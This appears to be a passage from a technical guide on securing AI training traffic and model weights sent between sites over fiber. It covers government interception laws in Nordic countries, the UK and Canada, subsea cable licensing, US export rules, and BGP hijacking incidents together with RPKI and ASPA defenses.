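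A special court decides what the FRA may collect. According to the Law Library of Congress, the court must find that the FRA can't get the information in a less intrusive way and that its value clearly outweighs the intrusion. A permit can't be limited to one individual, but that rule doesn't protect a company. The FRA may also collect signals to keep up with technical developments and with how others protect their signals, and a new 400 Gb/s stream of ciphertext might attract attention for that reason alone.

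The FRA may not intercept communications between a sender and a receiver who are both in Sweden. This rule doesn't protect link B, because both of its ends are abroad.

Dark fiber gives less legal protection in Sweden than in the United States, where a company that only leases out strands probably doesn't have to build anything for interception. In Sweden, the duty to deliver signals falls on the operator that owns the border-crossing cable, no matter who lights it. An operator is a company that provides a public network or something that supports one, and the definition of a network includes its passive parts. A carrier that leases out strands in such a cable therefore probably has to deliver the signals on them, which it could do by putting a splitter at a connection panel. The carrier might argue that a cable used only for private networks isn't part of a public one.

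A laboratory that owned the cable and carried only its own traffic would probably not be an operator. The European Court's description supports this because it limits the system to cables owned by a communications service provider. Owning a cable outright therefore has a legal advantage in Sweden, but hardly any developer could justify building one across the country for a single 400 Gb/s channel.

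#### Norway

Norway calls its system facilitated collection. The Norwegian Intelligence Service orders providers to copy selected streams of traffic that cross the border. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 95 (2022–2023)* (2023), a set of amendments that the Norwegian parliament passed in June 2023, also requires providers to let the service install equipment on their premises and to help run it. Providers must give the service access to the traffic without any link encryption that they control. Encryption that link B's customer buys from a Norwegian carrier therefore wouldn't protect the traffic from the service, but the carrier can't remove encryption that the customer runs itself.

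The head of the service orders the mirroring, but the Oslo District Court must first permit it, for up to two years at a time. The service's request must name the providers and the streams, so it could single out one link. The service needs further permission to search the stored metadata or to collect the content of particular communications. The court doesn't hear the people affected or tell them what it decided.

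The service can also mirror traffic for 21 days without the court's approval, to check whether a stream carries enough cross-border traffic to justify a request. The law forbids any other use of that copy. A training run would probably send several checkpoints in that time, so the customer would be relying on the service to obey this restriction.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the duty covers anyone who offers access to an electronic communications network or service, as well as public messaging services on the Internet. A company that leases out fiber strands probably offers such access. The duty doesn't cover a laboratory that uses its own fiber for its own traffic, unless one of its public products counts as a messaging service.

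Norway introduced the law in stages. The government brought the section on mirroring into force in September 2022 so that the service could test and develop the system. Parliament left the starting date of the 2023 amendments to the government, so counsel should check which text applies when the customer signs.

The Tinius foundation and a private individual also challenged the scheme in court, arguing that it violates the constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights and EU privacy law. The Oslo district court gave judgment in March 2025 (Oslo tingrett, 2025). A customer can't count on litigation to end the mirroring, because the European Court of Human Rights allows bulk collection if it has enough safeguards.

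#### The United Kingdom

British law has the widest definitions of the three. Section 261 of the Investigatory Powers Act defines a telecommunications operator as anyone who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the United Kingdom or controlled from there. A telecommunication system is any system that exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy, which includes light in a fiber. Communications include signals "between things", so the gradients sent between training sites count as communications.

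Link B's customer controls a network with one end in London, so it is probably an operator, even if it sells no service to anyone. A company that provides the dark fiber is probably an operator too. Owning the whole cable would therefore not take the customer outside the Act, although in Sweden it probably would take the customer outside the equivalent rules.

The two main orders an operator can receive are an interception warrant, which requires it to help with an interception, and a technical capability notice, which requires it to be ready to help in the future. Being ready can include being able to remove encryption that the operator applied itself. The Secretary of State, a government minister, issues both, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve them. Only intelligence agencies can get bulk interception warrants, which are mainly for communications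 sent or received by people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man).

Regulations set out which duties a notice can impose. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a duty must be a reasonable way to keep it practicable for operators to give assistance. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt companies whose only telecommunications service is part of providing banking, insurance or other financial services. This suggests that the drafters thought the rules would otherwise cover some companies outside the telecommunications industry. AI developers have no similar exemption.

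Operators must keep both kinds of order secret unless they have permission to reveal them, so a carrier couldn't tell link B's customer about a warrant. If the order went to the customer's London office, a few staff there would know, but they couldn't warn their colleagues in Norway without permission.

The customer's own encryption stops carriers in Britain from supplying readable data, but it doesn't stop the government from ordering the customer to supply that data or from seeking the weights at the London site.

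### What the European Court decided in 2021

On May 25, 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. UK* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* that each country's bulk interception violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The court still allowed bulk interception, but required safeguards from start to finish, including independent authorization beforehand, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards.

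The British case concerned an older law under which ministers approved warrants without an independent check. Applications for warrants didn't say what kinds of search terms the agencies would use, and the agencies could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' sources.

Sweden already had a court to authorize collection, but its system had other defects. It lacked a requirement to consider people's privacy before giving intelligence to foreign partners, an effective way to review complaints afterwards, and a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data.

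The missing rule on destruction matters most to an AI developer because gradients and weights are mostly material of that kind. The court was protecting people, and it considered the initial copying of a stream much less intrusive than an analyst reading someone's messages. For a developer, the copying causes most of the harm if the traffic is unencrypted or someone can decrypt it later.

The legal changes since then follow the same priorities:

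- Britain had already replaced the law that the court judged. The 2016 Act requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and a later amendment added an independent check before agencies keep journalists' confidential material.
- Sweden passed a new Electronic Communications Act a year after the judgment and kept the duty to deliver border-crossing signals.
- Norway had postponed its scheme to wait for the judgments. Regjeringen (2021) concluded in a legal analysis that they didn't prohibit bulk collection but set criteria for it. The 2023 amendments then moved the main decision on mirroring from the head of the service to the court.

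Traffic on Link B is therefore about as likely to be copied as it was before the judgments, though more people outside the agencies now check the reasons for copying it. An unlawful interception might lead to a complaint and a ruling, but a ruling can't retrieve model weights that an agency has already shared with a foreign partner.

### Links through Ontario

A link between two American cities that runs through Toronto may soon come under a Canadian version of CALEA, the US law on intercept capability. The Canadian Senate passed the bill, C-22, by 58 votes to 6 on December 3, 2026 (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). It went back to the House of Commons with amendments, so it isn't law yet.

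The version that the Commons passed, published by the Parliament of Canada, applies to "electronic service providers". These include anyone who provides a service that involves transmitting or storing information, if they serve people in Canada or do any part of their business there. Unlike CALEA, the definition doesn't exempt private networks. An American carrier with a cable through Toronto would probably qualify, even if its customer had no site in Canada. A company that only leases out fiber strands could argue that it doesn't transmit anything.

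The cabinet could require certain classes of provider to build and maintain intercept capabilities. The public safety minister could order any other provider to do the same for up to two years, after hearing from the provider and getting approval from the Intelligence Commissioner. The provider would have to keep the order and its existence secret. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars per day.

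Like CALEA, the bill requires companies to be ready for interception but does not itself authorize it. The police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service would still need authority under other laws, which for an interception generally means a judge's approval. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, works under a separate statute.

#### Encryption under the bill

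Under this part of the bill, a provider would have to decrypt a customer's data only if it supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. The wording comes from CALEA, according to a senator quoted by Geist. Another senator proposed an amendment so that providers would never have to decrypt anything under this part, but the Senate rejected it 49 to 13. For a link through Toronto, the existing limit is enough as long as only the customer holds the keys.

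The limit is less clear for a developer that sells a chatbot in Canada, because the developer is then a provider itself. The bill protects data that a provider's customers have encrypted, but it doesn't clearly protect data that the provider encrypts for its own use, such as synchronization traffic. A provider may refuse any measure that would create a "systemic vulnerability" in its service, and this exception might cover a demand to weaken its encryptors.

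*Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee tightened the definition of such a vulnerability and added a test that every duty must be necessary and proportionate. The government opposes that test, so the Commons may remove it. The committee left in place a power to make providers store metadata, which the Commons version limits to six months. On a routed link, the stored metadata could include a record of when two encryptors exchanged traffic.

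The table puts the four countries side by side. "Own fiber" means a cable that a laboratory owns and uses only for itself.

| Country | Who has to act | Who authorizes | Would the customer hear of it? | Company leasing out dark fiber | Own fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Providers that receive an order | Oslo District Court, or the head of the service for 21-day tests | No | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
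| Sweden | Every operator that owns a border-crossing cable | A special court, for what the FRA collects | No | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| United Kingdom | Operators that receive a warrant or notice | Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner | Only if the customer receives the order itself | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Canada, if C-22 passes | Classes of provider set by the cabinet, and any other provider the minister names | For capabilities, the cabinet, or the minister with the Intelligence Commissioner; for an interception, usually a judge | Only if the customer receives the order itself | Unclear | Probably not covered, unless the laboratory also provides a service |

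### The other countries on the way

Link B still has to get from Sweden to Britain, perhaps through Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Each country has its own law, so the customer should ask the same questions about each, and should expect similar answers. Olsen (2023), in slides published by the Swedish exchange operator Netnod, describes bulk collection as common in most European countries and notes that several are changing their laws. If the customer has encrypted the traffic well enough for Sweden, one more country with similar powers adds little risk of anyone reading it.

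These questions are less useful where the state controls the carrier. China's three main carriers are state-owned, and its 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. In the United Arab Emirates, state bodies hold majority stakes in both main carriers. Such a government may be able to use its ownership to get the carrier's cooperation without an order that a court could review. A customer should assume that the carrier copies everything at the government's request and keeps no record that an outsider could check.

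Such a government may also be able to get the carrier to cut the service, and encryption can't prevent that. If training depends on the link, the customer needs a second path that avoids the country.

### Undersea cables and landing stations

The customer could avoid Sweden by using a cable under the North Sea. An undersea cable comes ashore at a manhole near the beach and runs to a landing station, where it joins the networks on land. Its amplifiers lie on the seabed and are very hard to reach, so an eavesdropper would do better at a landing station, which often houses several cables. The customer's main concern would then be the two landing stations rather than a long series of huts.

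Judging a subsea route also requires finding out who owns the cable, who runs each landing station and which country each station is in. This information may be easier to find than it is for a land route, because many countries require a license to bring a cable ashore.

In the United States, a 1921 law requires a license for every cable that comes ashore. Salgado's *Undersea Cables, Hyperscalers, and National Security* explains the process. The FCC grants the licenses and asks a group of agencies known as Team Telecom about security risks. The Justice Department chairs the group, and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security are the other full members. Once the group has the information it needs, it has 120 days for a first review. It can then clear the application, recommend standard conditions or begin a second assessment, which may end in special conditions or a recommendation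 to refuse.

According to Salgado, officials can influence a cable's design, route, equipment and staff. Team Telecom checks whether the owner keeps to the conditions and can recommend that the FCC revoke the license. In August 2025 the FCC adopted stricter rules for applicants controlled by foreign adversaries and added physical security and cybersecurity requirements.

Salgado thinks the process is slow and unpredictable and discourages companies from building cables on new routes. More routes would make the network harder to disrupt, so stricter licensing also harms security in this respect. Still, a customer may be able to learn from the conditions who can operate the cable, from which country, and what the owner has promised the government. The conditions don't show that the government stays out of the traffic, because one purpose of the review is to protect law enforcement interests.

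Other governments attach conditions too. Salgado reports that China may permit a cable through the South China Sea only if a Chinese carrier is among the owners and a branch lands in China or Hong Kong. A cable between two other countries could therefore involve China even if the customer never chose that. Some hyperscalers have built their cables through the Java Sea instead. Salgado also thinks the US government is unlikely to license a cable between the United States and Hong Kong.

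Link B doesn't touch the United States, so its customer would look for British and Norwegian permits. An undersea route would avoid Sweden and the countries after it, unless the Norwegian part still runs through Sweden on its way south to the coast. Norwegian and British law would still apply because the link's two ends would remain in those countries.

### When encrypted data in transit is not an export

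A developer subject to US export law also has to consider whether sending its technology abroad counts as an export. Section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations says that sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- The technology or software is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it from the sender to the intended recipient.
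- The encryption meets FIPS 140-2 or its successor, with key management that follows federal guidance, or uses other means that are at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The encryption can begin and end at each party's "in-country security boundary" rather than at the servers, so an encryptor at the edge of each site is enough if the unencrypted part of the path stays in the same country as the site. The rule also forbids giving any third party the means to decrypt, so an encrypted wavelength doesn't qualify if the carrier holds the keys.

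Data passing over the Internet doesn't count as stored, so packets that happen to cross China don't break the fourth condition, but a backup deliberately kept there does. A carrier or agency that obtains only the ciphertext hasn't received an export.

This rule can apply to a link between two American sites that passes through Toronto. It may be unnecessary there, because the same section also excludes transfers from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person.

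The rule covers only the transmission and does not permit the recipient to have the technology. If a developer would need a license to give the technology to someone abroad, it also needs one to give that person the decryption key when it knows the key will release the technology, so it can't avoid export controls by sending encrypted weights first and the key later.

#### Whether model weights need a license

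The United States has written one export control specifically for model weights, and it never took practical effect. In January 2025, the Commerce Department created category 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

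The department promised a replacement when it withdrew the 2025 rule. Unless a newer rule is now in force, most model weights belong to the general category EAR99. A developer can usually send EAR99 items to Norway or Britain without a license, but not to embargoed countries or listed companies, or for prohibited military uses. Because the rules may change, a developer should check the current list before the first transfer and again before adding a site in another country.

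For link B, the developer must first find out whether US law applies. Weights originally sent to Norway from the United States are usually subject to the regulations, but weights that a European company trains there may not be. If the customer already runs validated encryptors, encrypting to the standard in section 734.18 costs little extra, and the developer won't have to revisit the question of transit if the controls return.

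### When to reroute, encrypt or keep the weights in one country

The decision depends mainly on whether the route passes through a country or ends there. A government along the way can get only what the carrier has, which is ciphertext if the customer runs the encryption, but a government where the route ends can go to the site where the data is readable.

**Encryption is enough** for a country that the route crosses between the two sites when only the customer holds the keys, the encryptors use post-quantum key exchange, and training can continue if the link fails. Sweden on link B and Ontario on an American link can both meet these conditions. Any backup path has to meet them too.

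**Rerouting** makes sense when the traffic fails one of those tests and the customer can't fix the problem in time. If upgrading the encryptors would take a year, that is a good reason to avoid a country that records traffic in bulk, because the upgrade won't protect traffic already recorded. Other good reasons to reroute are a state-controlled carrier on the only path and a contract that forbids the data from entering a country, even encrypted. If the encryption is the only problem, replacing the encryptors is usually better, since a new route also has to be checked and may change later.

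**Keeping the weights on one side of the border** is the right choice when the customer wouldn't accept the other country's government having a copy, or lacks an export license it needs. A private cable or better encryption doesn't help, because the far site has to decrypt the weights to use them. A developer willing to store its weights in a London data center has already accepted most of this risk, and the link adds little to it.

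This choice rules out most of the training methods that links like B are meant for, because those methods put a full copy of the model at both sites. The far site could still prepare training data, run a smaller model that the developer is willing to lose, or send requests to the main model and receive its answers. That traffic would rarely fill 400 Gb/s, so the customer should decide where the weights may go before ordering the link.

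## Using routed networks and limiting the harm from BGP hijacking

An attacker who isn't on link C's path may still be able to divert its packets, even from another continent, with a BGP hijack, which is a false route announcement that draws traffic for someone else's addresses. IP transit is vulnerable to this, as are backup paths over the Internet and management traffic such as staff logins and software downloads. Dark fiber and wavelengths are not themselves vulnerable, because a route announcement can't move light from one strand to another. However, links A and B are exposed if they fall back to the Internet or if staff manage their equipment over it.

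A hijack can also divert traffic meant for a private fiber link if the site's router connects to both the fiber and the Internet. If that router accepts a false Internet route to part of the far site's addresses, it may send the traffic over the Internet connection instead of the fiber. The customer can prevent this by rejecting any route to its own addresses that arrives from outside its network.

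### How a false route wins

The Internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each have one operator and a number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Each AS that passes on an announcement adds its own number to a list called the AS path. The number at the far end of the list identifies the origin, the network where the addresses are supposed to be. BGP itself has no way to check whether an announcement, including its path and origin, is accurate.

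Operators write the size of a block as a number after a slash, and a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 has 1,024 addresses and a /24 has 256. A router that has several routes to an address always uses the one for the smallest block. If the blocks are the same size, it applies its operator's business preferences and then usually takes the shorter path.

Suppose that link C's encryptor at the cluster has an address in a /22, and an attacker announces a false route.

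| True route | False route | Where the packets go |
|---|---|---|
| /22, path of 2 networks | /24, path of 5 networks | To the attacker, because the block is smaller |
| /24, path of 4 networks | /24, path of 2 networks | Usually to the attacker, because the path is shorter |
| /24, path of 2 networks | /24, path of 4 networks | Usually to the cluster |

A false route is most dangerous when it covers a smaller address block than the real route, because routers that receive it will prefer it. Most networks ignore routes to IPv4 blocks smaller than a /24. If the true owner already announces the encryptor's /24, the attacker can only announce the same /24 and will probably capture traffic from just part of the Internet.

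The attacker can then drop the packets, which takes the link down, or impersonate the cluster and answer them, which works only if the sender's equipment accepts the impostor. The attacker can also copy the packets and pass them on to the real cluster. *BGP hijacking classification*, by Cho, Fontugne and colleagues, calls this interception. Interception is harder to arrange because the attacker needs a path back to the cluster through networks that haven't accepted the false route. It is also harder to notice because the link keeps working, with perhaps a little more delay.

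### What signed records can check

RPKI is a certificate system in which address holders sign statements about who may announce their addresses. Each statement, called a route origin authorization (ROA), names an address block and the AS that may originate it. A ROA can also include a maximum prefix length, which permits that AS to announce smaller blocks within the named block.

A network that performs route origin validation (ROV) compares each announcement with these records. The route is valid if the origin and the block size match a record, and invalid if a record covers the block but doesn't permit the announcement. Networks that perform ROV normally reject invalid routes. If no record covers the block, they accept the route, because rejecting it would cut them off from every network that hasn't signed any records.

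ROV checks only the network number at the end of the path, and an attacker can write anything there. In a forged-origin hijack, the attacker announces the victim's addresses with the victim's number as the origin and the attacker's number next to it. The route is valid as long as the block is no smaller than the record allows. A loose maximum length makes this much worse because it also approves blocks that the owner never announces, which an attacker could announce without competition. For example, a record for a /16 with a maximum length of 24 approves all 256 /24s inside it.

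ASPA, the newer addition to RPKI, closes part of this gap. An AS publishes a signed list of its upstream providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic. APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific address registry, gives the example of an attacker, AS5, that pretends to be directly upstream of AS1. A network that validates the path looks up AS1's list, doesn't find AS5 and rejects the route. AS5 could insert one of AS1's real providers between itself and AS1, but that would make the path longer and would work only if the provider hasn't published its own list.

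ASPA also has gaps. Zhang and Herdes point out in *ASPA* that a provider can deceive its own customers by falsely claiming a direct connection to the victim. ASPA records list only providers, so they can't disprove a connection between two networks that exchange traffic as equals.

An attacker can also leave its own AS number out of the path, so that the victim appears to be directly connected to the network that receives the announcement. Neither ROV nor ASPA detects this. The long-standing remedy is to check that the first number in the path belongs to the neighbor that sent the route. To test whether carriers do this, Herdes, Walters and Zhang (2026, *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*) sent deliberately malformed routes from Cloudflare's network to 14 of the largest. Cogent, Arelion, GTT, PCCW, Orange, Tata and AT&T rejected them. Verizon, NTT, Lumen, Zayo, Sparkle, Liberty Global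 and Telefónica accepted them. Verizon, Lumen and Zayo are among the main suppliers of fiber to AI developers, so a buyer may well be dealing with one of them already.

| False route | ROV | ASPA | First-AS check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's number as origin | Rejects it if the owner has signed a record | Not designed for this | No effect |
| Victim's number as origin, block smaller than the record allows | Rejects it | Usually rejects it if the victim has listed its providers | No effect |
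| Victim's number as origin, block within the record's limits | Accepts it | Usually rejects it if the victim has listed its providers | No effect |
| The same, with the attacker's number removed | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |

All of these checks apply to announcements. None of them shows where the packets actually go, as Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond origin validation*.

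### How many networks sign and check

Hurricane Electric, a large network operator, found that 67.16% of announced blocks had a signed record on July 26, 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Earlier in the year, APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reported that 60.3% of routes were valid, 37.7% were unsigned and 2.0% were invalid. China accounts for part of the recent growth. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with a signed record rose from 4% to 81% in a few months from April.

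Far fewer networks check the records. Li, Xu and Chung (2026), in *RScope (or RoVista+)*, announced their own address block and gave different networks' validation software different records for it. If a network lost contact after receiving a record that made the route invalid, they inferred that it or another network on the path had rejected the route. By comparing the timing, they could often tell whether the network had rejected it itself or a provider had done so first. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 (13%) were protected and only 1,127 (5%) validated routes themselves. A buyer shouldn't rely on their slides' figure of about 74% validation among the 5,000 largest networks, because that would be 3,700 networks, more than three times the total they found.

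The largest networks matter most, because one that rejects a false route can protect hundreds of smaller networks behind it. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the Internet, because so many major networks reject them.

ASPA adoption is still low. The number of networks with a published provider list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*, and Hurricane Electric counted 2,543 on September 2, 2026, or 2.89% of networks. Three of the five regional registries accepted these lists by July, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. Very few networks use the lists to reject routes yet. Hurricane Electric does so for routes from all its customers and peers, according to *Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering*.

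### Hijacks that validation hides from the victim

*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, shows why choosing a provider that validates route origins isn't enough to protect a customer from hijacking.

Suppose link C's provider rejects a false /24 and keeps the true /22. The provider then hands the packets to the next network on the way to the /22. If that network doesn't validate routes, it has accepted the false /24 and sends the packets to the attacker. The provider's own routing table shows only the true route, so anyone there who investigates will see nothing wrong in it.

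Chen and colleagues found a live example at SEACOM, a carrier that validates routes. SEACOM had rejected an invalid /24 inside a block belonging to SingNet in Singapore, and its public diagnostic tool listed no route to the /24. But a traceroute from the same tool in February 2025 ended at a network in the Philippines, because SEACOM had passed the packets to Sparkle, which didn't validate routes at the time. The Philippine network probably announced the /24 by mistake, since its parent company's principal shareholder is SingNet's parent. The announcement was visible from October 2023 to April 2025, so a mistake like this can go uncorrected for a long time. Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

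To find more cases, the researchers compared daily routing tables from three public collection points. They looked for networks that had only the legitimate route while another network on their path had a conflicting, unauthorized one. In the first two months of 2025 they found 110 incidents, 91 of which involved a smaller block of addresses inside a larger one. Most lasted a week or less, but 12.7% lasted more than 30 days. They linked 67 of the 110 to poor route engineering, so the total isn't a count of attacks.

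They also simulated hijacks on a map of the Internet, using published measurements of which networks validate. They tried every combination of sender, target and hijacker. The table gives the share of combinations in which the hijacker got the sender's traffic.

| | No network validates | Validation as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller block, sender's network can see the false route | 98.6% | 41.9% |
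| Smaller block, sender's network can't see it | 0% | 14.1% |
| Same-size block, sender's network can see the false route | 35.4% | 10.6% |
| Same-size block, sender's network can't see it | 0% | 0.2% |

Partial validation explains why the hijacks in the 14.1% are hidden, but nearly all of those senders would have lost their traffic anyway if nobody validated. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the 14.1% as a risk that arises solely from partial validation. Validation cuts the overall success rate of hijacks, visible and hidden, from 98.6% to 56.0%. This is a good reason to choose a provider that validates, but a normal-looking routing table from that provider doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. The percentages are approximate because the simulation leaves out complex routing policies. The researchers think hidden hijacks may now be getting rarer as more networks validate.

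The figures for same-size blocks are the most useful for link C. If the true owner announces the encryptor's /24, an attacker succeeds in about 11% of combinations instead of 56%.

Measurements of real traffic are more encouraging than the simulation. In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 169.5 million traceroutes between April and July 2026 toward 2,764 IPv6 blocks that someone was announcing invalidly. Where an acceptable route to a different origin also existed, 88.6 to 97.2% of the traces that they could assign to a single origin took it. But many invalid announcements are errors rather than attempts to attract traffic, and a deliberate attacker would probably attract more of it. None of these studies covers forged-origin hijacks that pass validation, which the incidents of 2025 and 2026 relied on.

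### Three incidents

#### China Telecom and the dispute over intent

In October 2018, Chris Demchak and Yuval Shavitt published "China's Maxim – Leave No Access Point Unexploited", which accused China Telecom of deliberately using its equipment in North America to draw foreign traffic through China. In one of their cases, traffic from Canada to South Korean government sites went through China for about six months in 2016. In *IP Hijack Attacks*, Shavitt credits the paper with influencing governments' attitudes toward China.

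China Telecom was involved in several major routing leaks between 2010 and 2019, but Kentik, which analyzes Internet traffic, concludes that many of the incidents from that period were probably the result of poor safeguards rather than intent. Kentik knows of no major leak by a Chinese carrier since China Telecom joined MANRS, an industry program for better routing practice, in late 2020. LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents* explains that "hijack" usually suggests intent and "leak" an accident.

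The improvement after 2020 is consistent with either carelessness or deliberate diversion. A careless carrier would stop leaking routes once it installed better filters, but a carrier that had been diverting traffic on purpose might also stop after a widely read paper exposed it. Routing records show where traffic went, but not why or whether anyone copied it on the way.

An accidental detour gives the carrier in the middle the same access to the packets as a deliberate one, so Link C's customer doesn't need to decide which it was. These diversions could last for months because the traffic still arrived, so a customer watching only for outages would have missed them.

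#### A hijack obtained with forged papers

In July 2025, an attacker announced addresses belonging to LACNIC, the Internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes how the two registries traced the announcements to the AS number of a small Indonesian Internet provider. The provider, which the registries at first suspected, was not involved. The attacker had impersonated it, using forged documents and a similar domain name to persuade a multinational carrier to connect them under the provider's AS number.

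The attacker then sent out three bursts of false routes, on July 9, 10 and 12, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. The routes gave other networks' numbers as the origin so that they wouldn't be invalid. LACNIC learned of the problem because a user's email didn't arrive. The staff took it for an ordinary fault and left it for the next day.

A 2 TB model takes 13 minutes 20 seconds to cross link C, so either of the two longer bursts would have been long enough to capture a full copy. An alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late to stop a hijack this short, so the equipment itself has to block data from going to an impostor.

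RPKI worked in this case, and the failure was in the carrier's paperwork. APNIC recommends that carriers call the contact listed in the registry before connecting a new customer and stop accepting letters of authorization, which are easy to forge. It also thinks ASPA would have made the attack far harder, because the victims' provider lists wouldn't have included the Indonesian company.

#### The Hetzner hijack of August 2026

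The most instructive case for link C began at 20:57 UTC on August 28, 2026. Softaculous, which makes the server management program Virtualizor, ran its update service and customer website on addresses belonging to the German hosting company Hetzner. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the company's own account, includes measurements of the false route taken every 10 minutes.

Hetzner announced the Softaculous servers' addresses as part of a /16. A Romanian hosting network, NexonHost, announced a /24 inside it that contained the servers, and gave Hetzner as the origin. Its provider, Zet.net, passed the route on to the rest of the Internet. Madory (2026) explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that the route was valid because Hetzner's signed record allowed blocks as small as a /24. Nobody has established who was responsible. It could have been an intruder in NexonHost's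 network or one of its customers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Aug 28, 20:57 | The false /24 appears |
| Aug 28, 21:30 | A certificate for the Softaculous domains appears in a public log |
| Aug 29, about 08:50 | Hetzner announces the same /24 itself, and the diversion drops to almost nothing within minutes |
| Aug 29, about 14:10 to 14:30 | Hetzner withdraws its /24 |
| Aug 29, about 19:55 | The false /24 returns |
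| Aug 30, about 05:45 | Hetzner announces its /24 again, and the false route disappears |

The hijack lasted 33 hours from start to finish, as news stories reported, but the false route was active for only about 22 of those hours and was unstable even then. At the peak, about 72% of the 368 networks that Virtualizor checked were sending traffic to the attacker. The average over the whole period was about 28%.

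The attacker used the diverted traffic to get a genuine certificate from Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority that issues one to anyone who can show control of a domain's server. Let's Encrypt tests for control from several places around the world, which exposes a hijack if only some networks accept the false route. This time no other /24 competed with the false route, so enough of the tests reached the attacker's server to pass. According to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), the certificate was issued 33 minutes after the first false announcement and covered 26 domain names.

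With that certificate, the attacker's server could pose as the update service without triggering a warning. Some customers' machines requested updates during the hijack and received a malicious package. Virtualizor's software didn't check updates for a signature, so it installed the package. The company believes this affected only a handful of servers, but it can't list them because the requests never reached its logs. One hosting provider found the package's changes on 5 of its 34 machines.

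At least four ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack or greatly reduced it:

- Zet.net could have rejected Hetzner's addresses when they came from a customer with no right to them.
- Hetzner could have signed a record for the /16 alone, which would have made the false /24 invalid. It had done so by September 3.
- Hetzner could have kept its own /24 in place after the first wave.
- Virtualizor could have signed its updates, so that customers' machines would have refused the malicious package even with the hijack at its peak.

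Like many customers who rent a cluster, Softaculous depended on addresses that another company owned, so it could neither sign the records nor announce the /24. Hetzner never warned Softaculous, which had to report the hijack to Hetzner and escalate repeatedly. The first countermeasure took almost 12 hours.

### What a hijack would do to link C

If an attacker hijacks the address of the cluster's encryptor, the laboratory's packets go to the attacker, but the cluster's packets still reach the laboratory. What the attacker gains depends on how the two ends recognize each other.

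If the encryptors accept only certificates from the laboratory's own private authority, the attacker receives ciphertext. The laboratory's encryptor soon stops getting proper replies, closes the session and tries to start a new one. The attacker can't prove that it is the cluster, so no session starts and no more data leaves. The laboratory loses the link until the hijack ends. The attacker learns when the laboratory was sending and how much, and may keep the ciphertext to try to decrypt later. If the attacker instead forwards the packets to the cluster, the session continues unaffected and the attacker can watch for longer.

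The attacker may be able to get a certificate in the cluster's name from a public certificate authority within an hour. If the laboratory's encryptor accepts any certificate from a public authority, it then sets up a new session with the attacker and sends weights the attacker can read. Requiring the laboratory to prove its identity as well doesn't help, because an attacker who only wants to receive data can accept whatever proof the laboratory offers.

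Unsigned downloads could be even worse. A training site fetches software packages, drivers and container images from the Internet, and most of these don't pass through the tunnel. If they are unsigned, an attacker who hijacks the supplier's addresses can deliver malicious code to machines that hold the decrypted model. This attack doesn't involve the laboratory's own addresses or encryptors, so link A's customer is also exposed to it.

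| Setup | Hijack that drops traffic | Hijack that impersonates an end | Hijack that passes traffic on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel with private certificates at both ends | Link down | Link down | Ciphertext, timing and volume |
| Tunnel that accepts public certificates | Link down | Readable weights, gradients and passwords | Ciphertext, or readable data if the attacker impersonates both ends |
| Unsigned software downloads | Updates fail | Malicious code inside the site | Altered code, if the download isn't encrypted or the attacker has a certificate |

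### Setting up a link over IP transit

The private certificate authority and the stop rule protect the data. The other steps mainly reduce how often the link goes down and how many packets an outsider can collect.

1. **Sign exact records.** The customer, or whoever holds its addresses, should sign a record for each block that it actually announces and allow nothing smaller. The encryptors should sit in a /24 that the holder announces permanently, with a record for exactly that /24. This avoids an awkward choice that the networking company Everywan noticed in the Hetzner case: the emergency /24 was valid only because of the loose limit that had helped the attacker. With a strict record for the /16, Hetzner would have needed a new record first, and Li and colleagues found that changes take 60 to 120 minutes to have an effect. The registry account also needs a strong password and a second login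 factor. In January 2024, an intruder used a stolen password, "ripeadmin", to change the records of Orange España, and networks that validate then rejected many of the company's own routes, as Kentik (2025) recounts.

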